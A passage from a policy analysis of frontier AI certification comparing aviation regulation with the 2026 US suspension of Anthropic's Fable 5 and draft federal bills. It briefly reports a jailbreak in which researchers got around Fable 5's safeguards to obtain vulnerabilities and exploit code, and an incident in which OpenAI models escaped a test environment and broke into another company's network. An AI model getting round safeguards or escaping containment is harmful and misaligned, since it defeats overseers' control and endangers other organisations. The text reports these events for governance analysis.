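A shared certificate for related models would reduce testing time. Suppose a full assessment takes 20 business days and a check of what differs in a related model takes five. One full assessment and three checks would then cover four models in 35 days, instead of 80 for four full assessments. The EU's code already lets a developer write one report for several models if it cannot explain one assessment without the others. Commission guidelines quoted by METR also treat everything a developer does to a model after its large first training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer cannot escape its earlier duties by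 renaming a retrained model.

Reviewers who look mainly at how a variant differs from the original depend on the manufacturer to describe the differences fully, which Boeing did not do for the 737 MAX. A part that is safe in one member of a family may fail in another. For example, Larkfield's filter might catch Heron's dangerous answers reliably because Larkfield trained it on Heron's writing style, but miss the same information from a successor that writes differently.

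Models in the same family can differ in the ability being rated. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity. Three weeks later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) emphasised complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. It would not have been safe to give Carbon a hacking grade earned by Argon just because both are called Gemini 4.

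A certificate for a family of models would be reasonable if it were based on tests of the most capable member with its safeguards off. The EU's code similarly defines "model" to include the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. Any new member that scored higher than the one tested would need its own assessment, and every member would need its own test of safeguards.

### Weights that nobody can recall

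Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own download page but cannot delete other people's copies. A recall would therefore stop some new downloads but leave existing copies in use. Aircraft are much easier to recall because the FAA keeps a register of their owners and can order repairs through an airworthiness directive.

A regulator could still move a published model into a higher tier, but could not make everyone with a copy follow the new conditions. European rules can treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version. A recital reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the code, limits such a company's transparency commitments to its own modification. That is fair for an identifiable business, but it does nothing about an anonymous user with a downloaded copy.

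The rating before publication therefore has to allow for what people will be able to do with the model years later, after removing its safeguards and attaching better tools. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by waiting. The code's examples of safety measures include withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually. If Larkfield offered Heron only through its own servers for six months, outsiders would have time to find abilities its testers had missed. On METR's trend, the frontier would also have advanced about threefold, so publishing Heron would add less to what people could already do with other models. However, researchers and small companies would have to wait half a year for a model that was no longer among the best.

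The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. The logic is sound, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. But it means that one company's decision to publish weights can lower the security required of many others. The code also does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at something different.

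### Changing a rating and moving a threshold

In a certification scheme, Larkfield would supply new evidence about Heron and the agency would decide its tier, within weeks if necessary. A new rating would affect only Heron. The agency or the legislature would set the thresholds separately, by public rulemaking, because a new threshold can affect every model near it.

Under the EU's code, the developer updates its models' ratings and also writes the capability tiers in its own safety framework. It must reassess the framework at least once a year and send any update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with an explanation of the changes. A developer with a borderline model could therefore change the model's rating or redefine the tier. The Commission controls only the compute threshold that brings companies under these duties.

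That threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but the European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. In a statement published among the *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the chapter said they had assumed about five to 15. The chairs wanted the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on new developments. In very rare cases, they would also allow emergency updates to the code that could take effect immediately.

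A regulator that moves a threshold also has to decide how to treat existing models. An airliner normally has to meet the standards in force when its maker applied for certification, and the FAA orders changes to older aircraft only when it finds an unsafe condition. The same approach would work for models that run on their developers' servers, since most are used only briefly. Published weights can stay in use indefinitely, so if the threshold was too lenient when a developer released them, the regulator cannot correct it for that model.

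## April to August 2026: a voluntary federal review and an emergency suspension

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline, although the government had no public way to rate them and no set procedure for withdrawing a model. The events leading to this began in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic warned of its hacking abilities and, according to a Reuters report by Freifeld, held it back from wide release. Selected organisations could use it through the Project Glasswing programme to find and repair flaws before attackers did.

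Mythos helped change official opinion in Washington. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that when President Trump revoked the Biden order, he discarded a tool for finding the risks that now worried officials. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that advanced models could find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex cyber operations with little human help. By early May the administration reportedly planned to screen models before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the president on 11 May to welcome the plan and cited Mythos as a reason to move beyond voluntary oversight led by developers.

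On 19 May the White House's cyber office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The White House then abruptly postponed the signing, to which it had already invited leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

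### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to create a test for models and a framework for reviewing them. The three departments must consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department, which the May draft had left out of this group.

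The test is a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. It must include a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns that determination to the director of the NSA. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

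Unlike the compute thresholds in state law, this threshold depends on what a model can do, but it covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside the order if it were poor at hacking. The secrecy is also broader than it needs to be. A regulator has good reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train a model on them. But if the threshold itself is secret, developers can't plan for it, and outsiders can't check whether officials applied the same standard to two companies.

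Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, though many press accounts describe them as coming before public release, which may be later. The order sets no standard a model must pass and no procedure for a model that reviewers find dangerous.

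The section on reviews ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

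### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

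Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) noted that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

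In the letter, Lutnick gave as his legal reason an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models, according to Freifeld, who reported on a copy of it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

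More of the evidence became public later. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, which Rozenshtein relays, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and sent the letter as a last resort after the company refused.

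Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but no new danger, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its models back, but several of the other models were on public sale, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

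The company also objected to the standard. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay two days before the letter.

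Accounts conflict about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. CEPA, a foreign policy research institute, wrote that the United States and Britain had reviewed the model. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if different parts of the government disagreed, which is a risk when no single office decides.

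### Reactions and the legal dispute

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already hostile. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The computer scientist Yann LeCun blamed Amodei, whose warnings about AI he called "ridiculous fear mongering".

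Allied countries had lost access as well, and some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, the advocate of private certifiers and a former adviser to the administration, was baffled that officials would loosen controls on chip sales to China while cutting allies off from a model. On 18 June members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about what they called a significant new application of export controls.

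It is unclear whether the department had the legal power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights or the source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules don't treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as an export, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

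Rozenshtein thought the directive's legal basis was at least plausible, especially for model weights. A rule limited to weights would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have barred some of the Anthropic researchers best able to fix the problem from working with the weights. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. A week later the government lifted the controls.

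### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

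In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes it harder to see why the original safeguards had justified an emergency. Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to its most capable models, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing for joint research.

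Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers could not tell from this explanation what they would have to do to get a suspension lifted.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. The companies benefit from low scores, so a regulator would want to set the scale itself. But even an industry scale would have let both sides argue about something more specific than whether the model was a "cyber weapon".

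OpenAI also faced restrictions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company limited its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June, after discussions with the administration. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July and called the government's reviews unsustainable.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and that CAISI, elsewhere in the Commerce Department, had done the work. No other department had reviewed the decision, and he said the law did not require such a review. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's pathway. That warning makes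 it hard to call the pathway entirely voluntary.

### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also listed Google and reported that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. There is no official public list of participants, and agreeing to a voluntary framework does not commit a company to submit any particular model.

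Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. The government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log who used it, and several officials from different offices would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. *Certified Safe* proposed testing checkpoints during training to get early warnings, which a review this late would miss.

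The framework reportedly excludes models with published weights. Small developers could benefit from avoiding the review, or they could lose customers who come to prefer models that the government has seen. The exclusion is backwards for safety, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours.

The framework would also limit access by "employees" during the 30 days. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework partly addresses the secret internal use that *Certified Safe* warned about. But a review this late can't prevent harm during development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models, at least one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the network of another company, Hugging Face.

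A month later, companies that had seen the framework were still relying on memory, because officials had not let them copy or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A source summarised the framework's definition of a covered model as "you know when you're making a new" frontier model.

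The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the document under freedom of information law, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish it. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it.

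### Compared with the grounding of an aircraft

On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) asked the administration what standards and evidence it uses when deciding to restrict a model, whether a company gets notice and an appeal, and what would lead it to lift a restriction. Aviation has answers to most of these questions, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows.

| | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
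|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published safety rules for the design | A published rule on military intelligence use, with no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be |
| Evidence | The FAA's order cited wreckage and satellite data from the second crash | No technical evidence in the letter; a verbal account of a jailbreak |
| Notice | None; immediate effect | None in the letter; immediate effect, though officials say they had asked for a fix first |
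| Appeal | Review by a federal appeals court | A licence application; no clear route of appeal against the order itself |
| Conditions for return | Draft changes published for comment, then made compulsory | Private negotiation, ending in two letters |
| Length | About 20 months | 18 days |

The lack of notice is the weakest complaint about the suspension, since the FAA can also ground an aircraft immediately. Published rules also didn't make the FAA quick to act. It grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, when several other countries had already done so. The Commerce Department acted before anyone reported harm from Fable 5, and an agency responsible for catastrophic risks should sometimes act that early.

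The larger differences are in the evidence and the conditions for return. Airlines and foreign regulators could read what the FAA wanted Boeing to change and judge whether the changes were enough. Anthropic's customers and competitors had only the company's account and a few letters, most of which became public through the press. The senators asked the administration to distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, fixable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk. Each would justify a different response, such as a repair deadline, a temporary limit on who may use the model, or a full suspension.

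### Whether the episode supports certification

Rozenshtein and the senators concluded that Congress should set standards and a process. A certification scheme could have settled in advance which discoveries would justify suspending Fable 5. If Anthropic and a regulator had agreed on a list of these discoveries, like the one the EU's code requires, and had included only universal jailbreaks, Amazon's narrow jailbreak would have led to a repair while the model stayed on sale. More testing before release would not have been enough alone, because the government had reportedly already tested Fable 5. Officials also needed a rule for how new evidence should affect an earlier approval.

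Opponents of licensing drew the opposite lesson. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever someone reports a vulnerability. The institute's Adam Thierer called the later framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A permanent certifier would have power over every major release, and officials could use that power against a company they disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that fear reasonable, although the evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were not concerned only about Anthropic.

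The senators also objected to unpredictable restrictions on commercial grounds, arguing that customers may choose a Chinese model if they think an American one could become unavailable overnight. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though share prices are weak evidence of what customers will do.

The danger Thierer describes is real, but rejecting certification would not remove it, because the Commerce Department suspended both models without any certification law. A law with public criteria and a right of appeal would make the power to suspend models harder to abuse, provided Congress also stopped the department from using export controls to bypass the law.

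## June to December 2026: rival plans for a federal gate

By December 2026 Congress had several draft bills that would let the government block a dangerous model under public rules, but it had passed none. The drafts, and the company plans that influenced the debate, differ on who should test a model and how much evidence the government needs before it can block one.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

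On 10 June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator able to block or reverse the release of frontier models. Two days later, the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both made by the company he heads. Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulating them on the model of the FAA. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency, as at the FAA, or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

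Anthropic had previously supported laws that required only transparency. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required useless work and missed the real risks. The company's experience with its own scaling policy, he said, was that a rigid list of requirements could easily direct 95 percent of the effort to things that turned out to matter little. By June 2026, he thought Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were real. He also warned that the aviation model might not be enough for long, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

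The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test also covers well-funded start-ups with no sales, which California's revenue test does not.

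These developers would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company, then publish a review and state whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

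The framework offers several ways to block a dangerous model. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

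The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it had fixed the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency, which legislators could combine as they chose. The agency might have to sue for each remedy, though it could act provisionally against an imminent danger. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court procedure. Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, whereas the FAA makes its own finding about each design. If the agency found a danger that the evaluator had missed, it could act only by showing that the evaluation was inadequate.

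Much of the framework calls for reviewing a developer's whole position rather than certifying each model. Suppose Larkfield publishes a risk report in January, an evaluator reviews it in February, and Larkfield releases Heron in March. Larkfield must publish a system card with Heron if the model is materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four areas, or has materially weaker safeguards. But nobody outside the company has to approve the card or examine Heron before the release.

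The design is reasonable because a full outside review of every release would be too slow, and a company-wide review can find a risky internal model that a release test would never cover. But the design is a weaker gate than Amodei's comparison with airliners suggests, since on METR's trend the time horizon of frontier models would more than triple between one six-monthly report and the next.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

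OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published about a week before Amodei's essay, calls for a test of each of the most capable models before public release, but the tester could not stop the release. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, it would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

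Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan's main objection was that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and developers submitted five models, three could go on sale untested. Khan suggested a different default, such as a short extension when CAISI runs out of time.

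A published warning would put some pressure on developers even without a veto. A developer that ignored one would have to justify that to customers, and OpenAI's plan opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms. Khan accepted that this might work for most of the plan but not for the worst risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

OpenAI also wanted Congress to copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks. It called this "reverse federalism". Khan pointed out that Congress can override a state law in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop the tests that would replace it. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the override came first, there could be a period with neither state rules nor working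 federal ones. OpenAI again argued in a later statement, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through CAISI.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a plan together. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan attributed her support to the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities.

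Their discussion draft of early June, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from enforcing certain AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on LessWrong, the pause covered laws on how companies develop models. States could still regulate what happens after release, for example by banning deepfakes. In exchange, developers with models above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and be audited twice a year by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government.

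If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supported the bill. Under the draft, a ban would therefore require separate decisions by the verifier, the attorney general and the court. Requiring all three protects developers from a hasty official, but each step takes time.

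Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan, with two more sponsors from each party, introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its three tiers sort developers by size, not models by capability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them as follows, with dollar amounts covering the previous three years.

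| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

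An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois, while a verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If Larkfield had earned $2 billion and spent $8 billion over three years, it would need an auditor but not a verifier, even if Heron were the most capable model in the world.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have verifiers accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects Heron to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so Heron would pass, although few regulators would knowingly accept those odds. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the FAA does not let more useful airliners fail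 more often.

A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if models the verifier had assessed turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier whose models lacked safeguards could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out. This rule gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, so the bill doesn't remove their incentive to choose a lenient one.

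#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, including its development and internal use. The Secretary could act when there is a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

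A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

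These rules would have supplied most of what was missing when the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5: a standard, written reasons, an appeal and stated conditions for return. They might not have settled whether Fable 5 met the standard. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models sold to the public could give an attacker the same help. The bill covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to support Anthropic's argument. But its separate exception for public information applies only to information available from sources other than foundation models, which would support the government.

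The bill makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give that reason again and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending every two years. The bill requires the under secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but it allows the thresholds only to be raised. If a dangerous model needed only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. Anthropic's framework starts with a lower compute threshold and allows a capability threshold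 to be added later.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, audits or incident reports. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The bill has no three-year limit like the one in the June draft. States could still regulate how companies and individuals use AI.

### A Senate draft and a leaked bill

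In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on Senate negotiations over a draft bill. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The same month, the California Democrat Schiff (2026) called in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

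On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the bill would apply only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, added that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a release.

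Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The claim about existing law is plausible, since Lutnick had needed only a letter to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved after that. But its own June framework had offered other grounds for action, such as a missing or inadequate evaluation, that did not require proof of an imminent catastrophe.

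The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had opposed any override unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework. After the criticism, the company told reporters that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

### The December bills

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline for a stricter law on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A Beyer press release carried by Targeted News Service dates the full discussion draft, called the SAFE AI Act, to 2 December.

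Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any release or internal use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FAA, by contrast, delegates such checks to company employees. Government employees would be less likely to repeat the 737 MAX failure, though after years inside one company they might still adopt the company's point of view.

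Besides setting a gate for finished models, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much computing and other resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if unintended actions by their models harmed other people.

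Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared the same week. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on private verifiers to assess the model. Of the federal plans, it is the nearest to aircraft certification, because an approval for each model is closer to a type certificate than to a company's licence. Hashim and colleagues, however, call it a licensing regime.

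Trahan also published a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Like the July version, it relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. But none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift.

Six of the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Whom or what it covers | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what grounds | Who updates the rules | Effect on state law |
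|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | One tier of developers, above 10^25 operations and a revenue or spending line | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps through a court, for one of four violations | An agency, which reviews coverage every year | No override without an equally strong federal law |
| OpenAI's plan, June | The most capable models, above a line not yet set | CAISI | Nobody | CAISI, working with developers | Overrides laws on the same risks |
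| Great American AI Act draft, June | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Licensed private verifiers | A court, if a verifier finds a product too dangerous and an attorney general asks | The government, which sets the verifiers' standard | Pauses laws on development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Three tiers of developers, all above 10^26 operations | Developers, with licensed verifiers for the top tier | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | An under secretary, by public rulemaking | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
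| MONITOR Act, December | Advanced models | Private verifiers | A Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | The regulator | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Frontier models | Government staff inside companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government, which sets safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |

None of the six sorts models into several capability tiers. The FRONTIER Act has the most tiers, and it assigns them by money.

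### The argument over who should test

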